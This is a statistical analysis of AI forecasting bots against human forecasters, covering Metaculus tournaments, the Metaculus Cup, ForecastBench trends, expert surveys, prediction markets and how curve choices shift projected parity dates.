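Chance can explain the variation among the first four scores, but not the bots' gain of 18.8 points (interval roughly 9 to 28) between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026.

A different mix of questions explains very little of it. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, and the spring 2026 season had fewer of these:

| | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
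|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | 3.47 (21 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |

(The numeric score leaves out six spring questions whose answers came from a small set of possible numbers.) If the 2025 bots had faced the spring mix of question types and kept their old score on each type, they would have averaged about −18.7 instead of −20. The new mix therefore accounts for a little over one point of the improvement, and better scores on every type account for the rest.

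Question types matter more for the earlier decline. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots averaged about −10. In the second quarter of 2025, they scored −20 overall but −14.8 on yes-or-no questions alone, so roughly half of the apparent fall came from the two formats that Metaculus had added. The other half is well within the margin of error.

The bots' small lead on numeric questions may come partly from how they enter forecasts. Forecasters answer these questions by spreading probability over a range of values. Some developers noticed that when the answer had to be a whole number, their bots could put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises the score without any better knowledge of the answer. Humans draw their curves by hand and can't easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a fairer format when it finds them. Excluding all numeric questions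 would have widened the spring gap from 1.25 points to 2.8.

In the second quarter of 2025, three of the bot team's ten members were Metaculus's own plain bots. In spring 2026 none were, and for the first time no plain bot made the tournament's top ten. Developers had also switched to stronger models, and the number of outside bots had grown from 54 to 111, which gave Metaculus more good ones to choose from. Better models and better scaffolds arrived together, so the tournament scores don't show how much each contributed.

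The bots were probably improving before 2026 as well. Metaculus kept a plain GPT-4o bot in the tournament throughout, and it fell from 4th of 55 bots in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. If its accuracy stayed about the same, the rest of the field must have improved. The evidence is rough, because Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt over that period, and a plain Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot moved up and down the rankings with no clear pattern.

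The rest of the field improved without gaining on the Pros, which suggests that the Pros improved too. The Pros had worked together for several seasons, and they told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than AI tools had. They also had three days per question in spring 2026, up from two in mid-2025. A head-to-head score measures the bots relative to the Pros, so a slope fitted to it can be negative even while the bots are getting better, if the Pros improve faster.

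How the gap closed over the unmeasured months is unknown. If the gain was steady from mid-May 2025 to late February 2026, it was about 2 points a month, more than double the rate on the model leaderboard. Much of the gain could instead have come at once, when developers switched to stronger models in the fall.

#### Forecasts that look more alike

The interval around the score narrowed from about 17 points wide in the second quarter of 2025 to 7 in spring 2026, though the bots and Pros shared a similar number of questions in each (93 and 99). The interval narrowed because the standard deviation of the question scores fell from about 42 points to 18, with the score on a typical question much closer to zero.

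The two teams were therefore giving more similar probabilities, as well as reaching a similar average. Better research by the bots could explain this, and so could Pros consulting language models before they answer. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, but Metaculus did not test how much the Pros relied on it. The summer interval is wider again, which is a reason not to give one season too much weight.

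Large disagreements between bots and Pros had made the earlier scores very sensitive to individual questions. In late 2024, Metaculus asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros gave it a 72% chance. The bot Pgodzinai gave it 3%, apparently because it used a market value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia instead of the correct $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from a factual mistake. Over 96 questions, that one answer raised its average by about 1.3 points, as much as the Pros' whole lead in spring 2026.

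### Level teams, unequal individuals

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots as individuals on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places, with GreeneiBot2 in tenth. Nearly every Pro finished ahead of every bot that spring, although the two teams were almost level. In the summer, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the first four.

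The likely explanation is that pooling helps the bots more. It reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share, and the bots seem to have more of these. In this invented example, the numbers are average squared errors:

| | Shared error | Individual error | One forecaster | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pros | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Bots | 3.6 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Averaging ten forecasts divides the part of the squared error that is individual to each forecaster by ten, but doesn't reduce the part they share. A typical bot here is far less accurate than a typical Pro, but the bot team and the Pro team are equally accurate.

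The Pros plausibly have less individual error because they see each other's forecasts and comments. A Pro who has overlooked something can correct it before the question closes, so each Pro's individual score already includes some of the benefit of teamwork. Bots work alone and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to judgment. One developer traced an 80-point loss on a single question to a mix-up of units. An error like that has little effect on the median forecast of ten bots.

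The spring results fit this account. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Most of the gain came from adding the second bot, probably because the leading bots run on similar models and share many of their errors. Larger teams did worse as they added weaker bots. The near-tie with the Pros applies to a small group of selected bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, close to what the best nine scored in the third quarter of 2024, although on different kinds of questions.

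Bots also lose places in the individual ranking when they miss questions, because it uses total scores. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and came 15th. Its average of 23.2 points per question was the fifth highest among the top 20 entrants. Ranking those 20 by average would still leave nine Pros in the top ten, so missed questions don't explain the Pros' lead.

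Individual places are noisy. In spring, the best Pro averaged 25.3 points and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, each with a margin of about six points either way. The number of bots also grew from 173 to 274, which gave them more chances to place high by luck. This may explain some of the drop from nine Pros to six.

The Pros' team also had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen only about once in a hundred seasons if every question were a coin toss. But a forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate. In late 2024, the lowest fifth of the Pros' forecasts averaged 2%, and the lowest fifth of the top bot's averaged 7%. With those two forecasts on the same question, the Pros gain 5 points if the event does not happen and lose 125 if it does. If such events happen 4% of the time, their total scores are about equal, even though the Pros win 96 of every 100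 questions. Wilson found the same pattern in the spring results, where many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that is open to anyone, human or bot. Its results get more press coverage than the Pro comparison, and the best bot's place has improved every time:

| Cup | Best-placed bot | Place |
|---|---|---|
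| Ended around June 2025 | Metaculus's plain bot, running o1 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th |
| Fall 2025 | Mantic | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd |
| Summer 2026 (standings on 20 August) | laertes | 1st |

Mantic, a British startup with a co-founder from Google DeepMind, placed eighth in a contest to predict 60 events, such as whether Kemi Badenoch would lose the leadership of the Conservative Party. *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* (Booth, 2025) reported that Mantic had beaten several professional forecasters.

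The summer 2026 standings come from de Neufville, who works with Preseen. A bot, laertes, led with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. Cassi's and Mantic's bots came fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places overall. The standings were not final, but they date from only eight days before Metaculus opened the fall Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027.

Alexander lists the Cup among the evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, citing an Economist report of 16 September 2026 on AI beating some of the best human forecasters. The Cup placings support only the narrower claim that AI beats some of them. On 20 August, a bot was in first place, and two humans were ahead of all the other bots.

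#### What about fifty questions can show

The Cup has about fifty questions a season, roughly half as many as the Pro comparison. Even if the difference between two entrants varied as little from question to question as the difference between the two teams did in spring 2026, with a standard deviation of 18 points, the margin of error over fifty questions would be large. It would be about 5 points either way on their average difference, or 260 points on the difference in their total scores. In the Cup, laertes led the best human by 40 points and the top five were all within 128 points of each other, so their order could easily have been different with another fifty questions.

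The turnover between seasons also suggests that luck played a large part in the rankings. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. If every regular participant were equally skilled, about two of the ten would have repeated by chance, so four repeats suggest that skill played some part too.

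A high place is also less impressive than the size of the field suggests. About 550 people entered the summer 2025 Cup, but only about 50 were regulars who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Because the ranking adds up points, occasional players have little chance of placing high. A plain bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th, which put it in the top 7% of all entrants but behind most of the 51 regulars. The same bot was 23rd of 42 regulars in the fall. In spring 2026, when 1,130 people entered, a plain bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 33rd of 54 regulars.

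The Cup rewards participation, which helps bots because they don't lose interest. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such research gives bots a real advantage in forecasting, but Cup results also reflect differences in how much time people put in. The Pro comparison controls for this better because Metaculus hires the Pros and nearly all of them answer every question.

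As on ForecastBench, more entries also give the bots more chances to win by luck. De Neufville, who works with a company that has done well in the Cup, nonetheless calls its placings closer to exhibition results than to results from strict head-to-head competition.

The improvement from 25th to first is too large and too regular to be luck alone, and it matches the narrowing gap in the Pro tournaments. The Cup has too few questions to show which side is now ahead. If the true difference between the best bots and the best humans is 1.25 points a question, as it was between the teams in spring 2026, distinguishing that difference from zero would take about 800 questions, or 16 Cups at fifty questions a season.

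## Dates given by surveys, platform crowds and commentators

Some people have used judgment, rather than a line fitted to scores, to estimate when language models will match superforecasters. Their estimates range from 2026 to 2040, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not clearly outperform human forecasters. Much of the spread arises because people were asked different questions. On Metaculus, the crowd gave a 98% chance that AI would beat a team of Pros at least once before 2030, but less than a 50% chance that AI would be better than humans at Metaculus forecasts by then.

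### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. More than half are economists or work on AI policy, so few are likely to have built a forecasting system. At its launch the panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute weights to represent the US population.

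The fifth wave, which the Institute published on 23 February 2026, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Respondents' comments suggest that a single entry would count if its difficulty-adjusted score were better than the superforecasters' median. One respondent wrote about beating that median "after difficulty adjustment", and another expected some system to beat it by luck.

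All three medians are more than a year later than the November 2026 date from the ForecastBench trend line. They now look late, because the best system was almost level with the superforecasters overall by July 2026. The superforecasters' date of 2028 could still turn out right, but 2033 would require AI systems to stall just short of matching them for about six years.

Good Judgment objected to how the Institute presented the result. In its blog post, the Institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting and left out a passage from the full report in which many respondents disputed what the milestone would mean. Some of those who named early dates thought the benchmark was easy to beat for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill, such as its data-heavy questions and its two-year-old human score.

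The 2028 median is therefore a forecast about a leaderboard. That doesn't make it wrong, because someone who expects a lucky entry to beat an old score in 2027 should answer 2027. But the same respondents would presumably have given a later date for AI beating a team of superforecasters who can talk to each other and revise their forecasts.

The superforecasters did not all think the benchmark was easy, either. One expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI", because it would take excellent calibration and the restraint to know when not to be confident. On ForecastBench, it wasn't. Cassi's entries went from 0.017 behind the superforecasters to almost level in about half a year. Many respondents also expected AI to do well on data-rich questions and struggle with geopolitics. AI caught up on dataset questions first, in May 2026, but it caught up on market questions only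 weeks later. (Some market questions are really about data series, so this is only a partial test.)

Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for another AI milestone, which suggests that their answer about ForecastBench had less to do with that benchmark's flaws than Good Judgment implies. In the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, respondents estimated when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

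AI also came close to the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey's eighth wave closed. The median forecasts for the longest such task by then were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two. This is another reason to expect that the panel's later ForecastBench dates will prove too late, though one example can't establish that the panel always underestimates the pace of progress.

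### One win or a lasting lead

Metaculus has several questions on AI matching human forecasters, and the estimates depend heavily on how much AI has to do:

| What has to happen | Crowd's estimate |
|---|---|
| Any AI system beats a team of Pros in a tournament before 2030 | 98% |
| A bot wins the Metaculus Cup before 2030 | 95% |
| A bot is among the ten best on a Metaculus leaderboard | January 2028 |
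| AI is better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts | August 2032 |

#### Beating the Pros once

In June 2025, *Forecasting AI Forecasting* recorded a 90% chance that AI would beat a team of Pros before 2030. By July 2026, the crowd of 207 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* had raised it to 98%. The spring 2026 near-tie between bots and Pros can't explain the increase, because Metaculus had not yet published that result. The question's page lists three reasons for a high estimate: the bots' strong results in the Cup, the number of tournaments still to come, and the need for only one victory.

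The last two reasons are almost sufficient by themselves. If Metaculus runs three seasons a year with a Pro team, there are about ten left before 2030. Suppose the bots never improve and have a one-in-three chance of scoring above zero each time. The chance of at least one win is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ = 98%.

A bot team that stayed one point behind the Pros forever would have roughly a one-in-three chance, given the margin of error on about 100 questions. The bots trailed by about one point on average in the two 2026 seasons. Someone could therefore accept the 98% without believing that AI will become the better forecaster.

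The calculation uses the pooled score of about ten bots, but *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes the condition as a single bot scoring above zero against the Pros' combined forecast, which is harder. The best single bot scored −4.5 in spring 2026. If that is the condition, a forecast of 98% depends on some further progress, though not much for a period of three and a half years.

A win would not settle the matter for everyone. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment insists that Metaculus Pros are not Superforecasters (a term it capitalises). The company requires at least 100 questions on its own public site before it will consider someone for certification, and it regards teamwork as part of the method. It says the leading AI companies have an open invitation to a direct contest, but none has accepted.

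#### Winning the Cup

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. About ten Cups remained in that period, including the summer one. If bots had an independent 15% chance in each, their chance of winning at least one would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. To reach 95%, their chance in each later Cup would only have to average 27%.

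The crowd therefore expected bots to improve somewhat, but not nearly enough to win most Cups. A bot was in first place in the summer Cup on 20 August, so that Cup may also have gone against the crowd's short-range forecast. Even a bot victory would be weak evidence that the 15% estimate was too low, since events with that probability happen about one time in seven.

Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from the company Preseen has already beaten every human in a narrower contest, a Metaculus tournament about finance called Market Pulse. A question only about whether a bot would win "a forecasting tournament" would therefore have resolved yes by July 2026.

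#### Joining the top ten

In September 2024, Metaculus (2024) opened a question on when an AI would be among the site's best forecasters. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* explains that this means a bot account in the top ten of a specified leaderboard. With 14 forecasters, the median forecast was July 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from February 2026 to January 2029. The median was 11 February 2028 in June 2025 and 23 January 2028 in a later copy of the page, which had 17 forecasters.

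This history contains little information because so few people have answered. A seven-month delay could mean that forecasters changed their views about AI, or just that three people with later dates in mind joined. Mantic's eighth place in the summer 2025 Cup may not have counted, because the question is tied to one particular leaderboard.

#### Being better than humans

The oldest question, from Metaculus (2021), is "When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?" According to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, an AI would have to be essentially superhuman to meet the question's criteria. The median forecast was March 2031 in June 2025. When Metaculus annulled the question (so nobody is scored on it), 185 people had answered and the median was August 2032. The question page gives no reason for the annulment.

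The estimate moved later while AI forecasters were improving, but a median date can move later just because time passes. In a copy of the page with 166 forecasters, 25% of the probability was on dates before late March 2026, 50% was before August 2030 and 75% was before February 2040. Once March 2026 has passed without the event, the first 25% is ruled out. The new median is then the old 62.5% point, which is around 2034 or 2035. A crowd that only removed expired dates would therefore have moved its median later by about four years.

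The drift to August 2032 is therefore poor evidence that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. The estimate itself is more informative than the drift. The median implies less than an even chance before 2030, though forecasters on the same platform considered a single win over the Pros by then nearly certain. The two crowds were not identical, but they were large and probably overlapped, so most of the difference must come from the wording of the questions.

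### Play-money markets on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly trade with play money. One of its markets, *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, compared AI with the combined forecast of everyone on Metaculus, an easier target than the Pros, and allowed any amount of scaffolding. The market's probability fell from 60% in a spring 2025 copy of the market to 47% in October. It was 51% shortly before the market closed at the start of 2026, when there were 50 traders.

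That 51% was not simply the chance that AI would do it, because the market had a fallback if nobody ran a decisive test. It would then resolve to the creator's confidence that one engineer with four months could have fine-tuned and scaffolded a pre-2026 model to get a better average Brier score than the community on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. If every trader expected this fallback and thought the creator would say 51%, the price would be 51% even if they were all certain that AI could win.

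Metaculus's leaderboard figures suggest that the answer should have been closer to yes. Claude Opus 4.5, the best plain model of November 2025, was about three points behind the crowd, and Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding added 5 to 11 points. Even 5 points would put a scaffolded version ahead. But the leaderboard mixes question types and uses log scores, so it doesn't quite match the test the market described.

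Another Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log loss than the Metaculus community*, covers questions that resolve within a year and does not require a live contest. One participant asked about someone in 2030 training an AI only on data from before 2024 and finding that it beats the 2024 human forecasts on that year's questions, which would count for 2030. The creator of the first market, by contrast, wanted to see AI win in a prospective study, where nobody knows the answers yet.

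Counting backtests can change the date by a year or more. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the test behind the claim that the AIA Forecaster matched superforecasters in late 2025. The system had a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds whose answers were already known. About 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date, and its live test had only 64 questions and no superforecasters to compare with. AI was level with superforecasters in 2025 if backtests count, but the first comparable claim based on live forecasts came in July 2026.

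### Cowen, Silver and other dated predictions

The best-known disagreement is between Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. On a podcast in 2025, Silver said he expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and Cowen said he expected one to two. Bastani and colleagues opened their October 2025 projection with this exchange and concluded that Cowen's estimate was closer to theirs. They thought the remaining gap was small enough that models could close it soon even if progress slowed, though they warned that the last part might be the hardest.

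Counted from October 2025, Cowen's window runs from October 2026 to October 2027, and Silver's from 2035 to 2040. On short-range questions, the evidence already strongly favours Cowen. If a match means no significant difference, scaffolded systems matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, slightly before Cowen's window opened. They also finished almost level with the Pros on Metaculus. If a match means reaching or passing the human score on a whole benchmark or tournament, the systems would need to do so by autumn 2027 for Cowen to be right, and the remaining gaps are very small.

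Silver's forecast of 10 to 15 years was much too long for the kinds of questions people have tested. It could still hold for harder tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or matching the best human team under ideal conditions.

The *AI 2027* scenario, which a group of AI forecasters published in 2025, gave about the same date as Cowen. According to *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, it rated forecasting ability on a scale where a human amateur scores 0 to 1 and a professional scores 1 to 2. In the scenario, the best AI reaches 1.0 in May 2026 and 2.1, better than any human, in August 2027. The May 2026 date was probably too late for scaffolded systems, because 1.0 is the bottom of the professional range and the bot team was already within about a point of the Pros in the season that ended in April 2026.

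Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, has not given a year. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* reports that he finds it odd to work so hard to improve people's probability estimates if AI could soon match or surpass the best of them. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, expects humans to keep a role where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition". In July 2026, Good Judgment said that language models had not equalled its superforecasters in client work, but acknowledged that the sample was small. It gave no scores, so outsiders cannot check this.

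#### A 60% forecast with an expired deadline

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave a 60% chance that AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, with the humans working without AI. The prediction would be met if AI beat superforecasters or got a better Brier score than a respected platform, such as Metaculus or Polymarket, on a representative set of questions.

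The deadline has now passed, and no published result clearly meets either condition. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters covered only ForecastBench's market questions and could easily be luck, and the Pros won both 2026 seasons on Metaculus. (They could use AI tools, so those seasons are an imperfect test of unaided humans.)

The headline is easier to satisfy than the detailed conditions, because AI has to beat only "most" trained humans. In the summer 2026 season, Pros took the first four places in the individual ranking and a bot came fifth. If ten Pros took part, as in spring, that bot outscored six of them. But it was the best of 274 bots on about 100 questions, so part of its score was probably luck. The headline is therefore better described as "not shown" than "false", and predictions given a 60% chance should fail about four times in ten.

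### The prediction that parity cannot settle

Ren and Khoja aimed their forecast at Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the book and newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. In their essay on AI as "normal technology", the pair predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

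Their reason is "irreducible error". Elections are partly decided by chance, which no forecaster can predict. If good human forecasters have already removed nearly all the error that skill can remove, AI can do only slightly better. In chess, by contrast, human players leave much room for improvement.

The two forecasts are easier to reconcile than Ren and Khoja suggest. Ren and Khoja ask about humans without AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor allow their humans some automation and stress teamwork. Both forecasts would be right if AI could beat individual superforecasters working unaided but not a team with software.

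*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, counts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. The results so far don't show that it has been falsified. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a year of near-ties, because if humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then level off. But near-ties would also occur if AI were on its way past humans and happened to be level with them in 2026.

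#### How much room is left

Astral Codex Ten tests the argument with a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves coauthored. On American football games and film revenues, prediction markets had only 3% to 6% less error than simple statistical models. This seems to support a low ceiling, since the markets' extra knowledge barely improved on predictions from a few basic facts.

Alexander replies that leagues deliberately make sports hard to predict by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. On Metaculus, the Pros' score is 0.13 better. Skill can therefore improve forecasts at least three times as much in geopolitics as in sports. But the disagreement is about how much the Pros still miss, and this comparison can't show that because the 0.13 measures only the improvement they have already made.

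There is better evidence that some avoidable error remains. Alexander bases his estimate of 40 to 50 for the world's best team on the group Samotsvety. The upper figure comes from the group's own track record, which he calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested 40. Even 40 would mean that the Pros, at about 35, have not reached the limit of accuracy. The AIA Forecaster improved on the market by averaging its own forecast with the market's, which also suggests that some avoidable error remains, because a market forecast without any could not be improved.

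Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim requires the remaining error to be small, not zero. The word "meaningfully" also gives them some leeway. Alexander calculates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, AIs at his three possible ceiling scores of 56, 65 and 85 would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. An improvement of four points would excite him, but someone else could reasonably call it marginal.

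Alexander expects the answer to start becoming clear by July 2027 and to be decisive by July 2028. The first date is plausible if progress continues at its old rate of 0.9 points a month. He put the best scaffolded systems at 31 points in July 2026, so they would reach about 42 a year later, six points above the Pros. A true lead of six points would probably be statistically significant after one or two seasons against the Pro team, which is the closest thing to the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

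Their claim is about geopolitics, but Metaculus also asks about car deliveries and company listings. If only a third of the questions were geopolitical, the margin of error on those would be about 1.7 times as wide as for the full set, and matching the full set's precision would take three times as many seasons. A bot team could have a clear overall lead by the end of 2027 while the result on elections and wars was still uncertain.

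## How the curve, the data and the finish line move the date

The fitted projections give dates more than seven years apart, although every one of them extends a straight line.

| Projection | Straight line fitted to | Systems counted | Human score to match | Projected date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Brier score against Chatbot Arena rating | 17 language models | Superforecasters' median, July 2024 | No date; a rating of 1406 | Too early: models reached the rating about 16 months before the parity announcement |
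| Karger and colleagues, 2024 to 2025 | Brier score against the logarithm of training compute | Probably nine of those models | Same | No date; 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations | Probably too early |
| *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, June 2025 | Brier score against release date | Three record-setting models | Same | December 2028 or May 2034 | Very probably too late |
| Bastani and colleagues, October 2025 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score against release date | Leading base models, given market prices | Same | November 2026 | No announced crossing; November's models should appear in early 2027 |
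| Bastani and colleagues, January 2026 | Same | Leading base models and scaffolded systems | Same | November 2026 | Almost level in July 2026; no announced crossing |
| Kučinskas and colleagues, March 2026 | Same | Same | Same | March 2027 | Open |
| Metaculus, May 2026 | Skill score against release date | Record-setting plain models with news | Pro forecasters, updated each tournament | June 2027 | Open |
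| Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | The Metaculus trend, plus about eight points for scaffolding | Scaffolded systems | Pro forecasters | Around the end of 2026 | Bot team 0.26 points behind in the summer season |

The people who projected these dates mostly agree that models are improving steadily. They differ on which systems to count and which humans those systems have to match, and some fitted their trends to very few data points. None of their release-date trends slows as it nears the human score.

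### The shape of the curve

Two of the scores that Bastani and colleagues published in October 2025 show how much the projected date depends on the curve's shape. GPT-4 scored 0.131 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in February 2025, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Many curves pass through both models' scores but reach 0.081 at very different times.

A straight line takes about 15 more months. Under exponential decay, the score instead shrinks by the same percentage each month, so progress slows in absolute terms. GPT-4.5's score was 77% of GPT-4's after 23 months. To match the superforecasters, the score then has to fall to 80% of GPT-4.5's, which takes

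23 × ln(0.081 / 0.101) / ln(0.101 / 0.131) = 19.5 months.

That curve heads towards zero, which no forecaster can reach, because some events really are uncertain. If an event has a true chance p, even a perfect forecaster who reports p has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). The average of that quantity over all the questions is a floor, and only the error above the floor can shrink. With a floor of 0.07, the error above it fell from 0.061 to 0.031 between the two models and has to fall to 0.011:

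23 × ln(0.011 / 0.031) / ln(0.031 / 0.061) = 35 months.

| Curve through the two scores | Score midway, in early March 2024 | Date it reaches 0.081 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1160 | Mid-2026 |
| Straight line on the Brier Index | 0.1155 | August 2026 |
| Exponential decay towards 0 | 0.1150 | October 2026 |
| Exponential decay towards 0.05 | 0.1143 | Spring 2027 |
| Exponential decay towards 0.07 | 0.1135 | Early 2028 |
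| Exponential decay towards 0.08 | 0.1127 | 2031 |
| Exponential decay towards 0.081 or higher | | Never |

These dates are illustrations from two points, not forecasts. (The published fit used more models and gave November 2026.)

Scores from before the crossing barely help to choose a curve, as the middle column shows. Midway between the two models, the straight line and the curve with a floor of 0.07 differ by only 0.0025, but their dates are more than a year and a half apart. If each model's score had a standard error of 0.006, roughly the uncertainty in the 2026 gap between a leading system and the superforecasters, researchers would need about two dozen independently scored models from around March 2024 to detect the difference. But a trend that includes only the best models has a handful of points in total.

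The curves separate more as they approach the target, but even then the evidence can be misleading. For October 2025, all the curves in the table that ever reach 0.081 put the best model 0.010 to 0.014 behind the superforecasters, but the best entries from that month were 0.017 behind. Anyone who had picked the closest curve in January 2026 would have chosen a high floor and a date in the 2030s. Then Cassi's May 2026 entry came within about 0.002 of the superforecasters. The straight line implied almost no gap for that month and the curve with a floor of 0.07 implied a gap of 0.009, so the best-fitting curve had switched from one end of the table to the other within half a year. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the later entries were scaffolded systems and the two starting points were base models.

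Knowing the floor would remove much of this uncertainty, but nobody can observe it directly. If every question were equally uncertain, a floor of 0.07 would mean that the true chances were all about 8% or 92%, and a floor of 0.081 would mean about 9% or 91%. That one-point difference is enough to change the projection from a crossing in early 2028 to no crossing.

Some evidence suggests that the floor is below the superforecasters' score. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, made the superforecasters' median forecasts more extreme by multiplying their log odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) by a constant. The forecasts scored best with a multiplier of 1.72, which turns 70% into about 81%. If a mechanical adjustment can improve the human forecasts, some of their error was avoidable. The paper found the best multiplier after the outcomes were known, so hindsight explains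 part of the gain. Still, pooled forecasts are often too cautious, because each forecaster has only some of the available information.

### Fitting only the record-setters

Most of the release-date trends include only models that led the field when they came out. This makes sense for projecting when the best AI will match superforecasters. Developers also release small, cheap models that nobody expects to lead, so a line fitted to every release would describe the typical model rather than the best.

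A measured score is part skill and part luck, and lucky models are more likely to set records. Suppose ten models all have a true Brier score of 0.110, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.006. The best of the ten will score about 0.101 on average, which is 0.009 better than its true score, or seven months of progress at 0.016 a year.

If researchers tested ten such models every season, luck would improve each season's best score by the same amount. The trend line would have the right slope but would reach the human score about seven months too soon. If the number of models tested grew over time, the slope would be wrong too. Luck would make the best of 100 equal models look 0.015 better than it is, but would give a single model no advantage on average. A field that grew from one model to 100 without improving would therefore appear to have made almost a year of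 progress.

ForecastBench grew from the 17 models that Karger and colleagues tested in 2024 to the 273 leaderboard entries that Dominus counted in August 2026. If all the entries had been equally good, that growth alone would have improved the record by about 0.006, or nearly five months of progress. The real effect is probably smaller, because most entries were far from the top and many shared models and questions.

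A lucky record can also make progress look too slow, because a later, better model stays out of the fit until it beats the lucky score. Something similar happened on ForecastBench's market questions in 2025, when GPT-4.5 set the record largely by copying market prices and newer models couldn't beat it.

The top scores on a leaderboard are often too close to identify the best system. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten leading bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. With that much noise, luck alone would spread ten equally skilled bots over about 6.7 points, more than the actual 5.7. These bots may well differ in skill, though, because selecting the top ten of 173 squeezes their scores together. A trend fitted only to record scores would keep the 18.9 and drop the rest, even though the gap between first and tenth place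 equals about six months of progress by plain models.

Researchers could remove most of this bias by using half of the questions to pick the record-setting models and plotting those models' scores on the other half. Metaculus already does this when it chooses its bot team, but nobody seems to have fitted a trend against release date this way.

### Base models and scaffolded systems on one line

A change of setup can also look like steady progress on a trend line. In their January 2026 update, Bastani and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base model released in October 2024 that scored 0.117, with the preview of Grok 4.20, a scaffolded system that scored 0.102 a year later. They treated the improvement of 0.015 as about one year of progress in language models, despite the difference in setup.

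The Bridgewater results give an idea of how much scaffolding helps. On 498 questions from ForecastBench's first round, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1221 by itself and 0.1076 inside the AIA Forecaster. That gain of 0.0145 equals about 11 months of progress at 0.016 a year, close to Metaculus's estimate of nine months. The gain may be too high, because the questions had already resolved and the searches could have turned up some of the answers.

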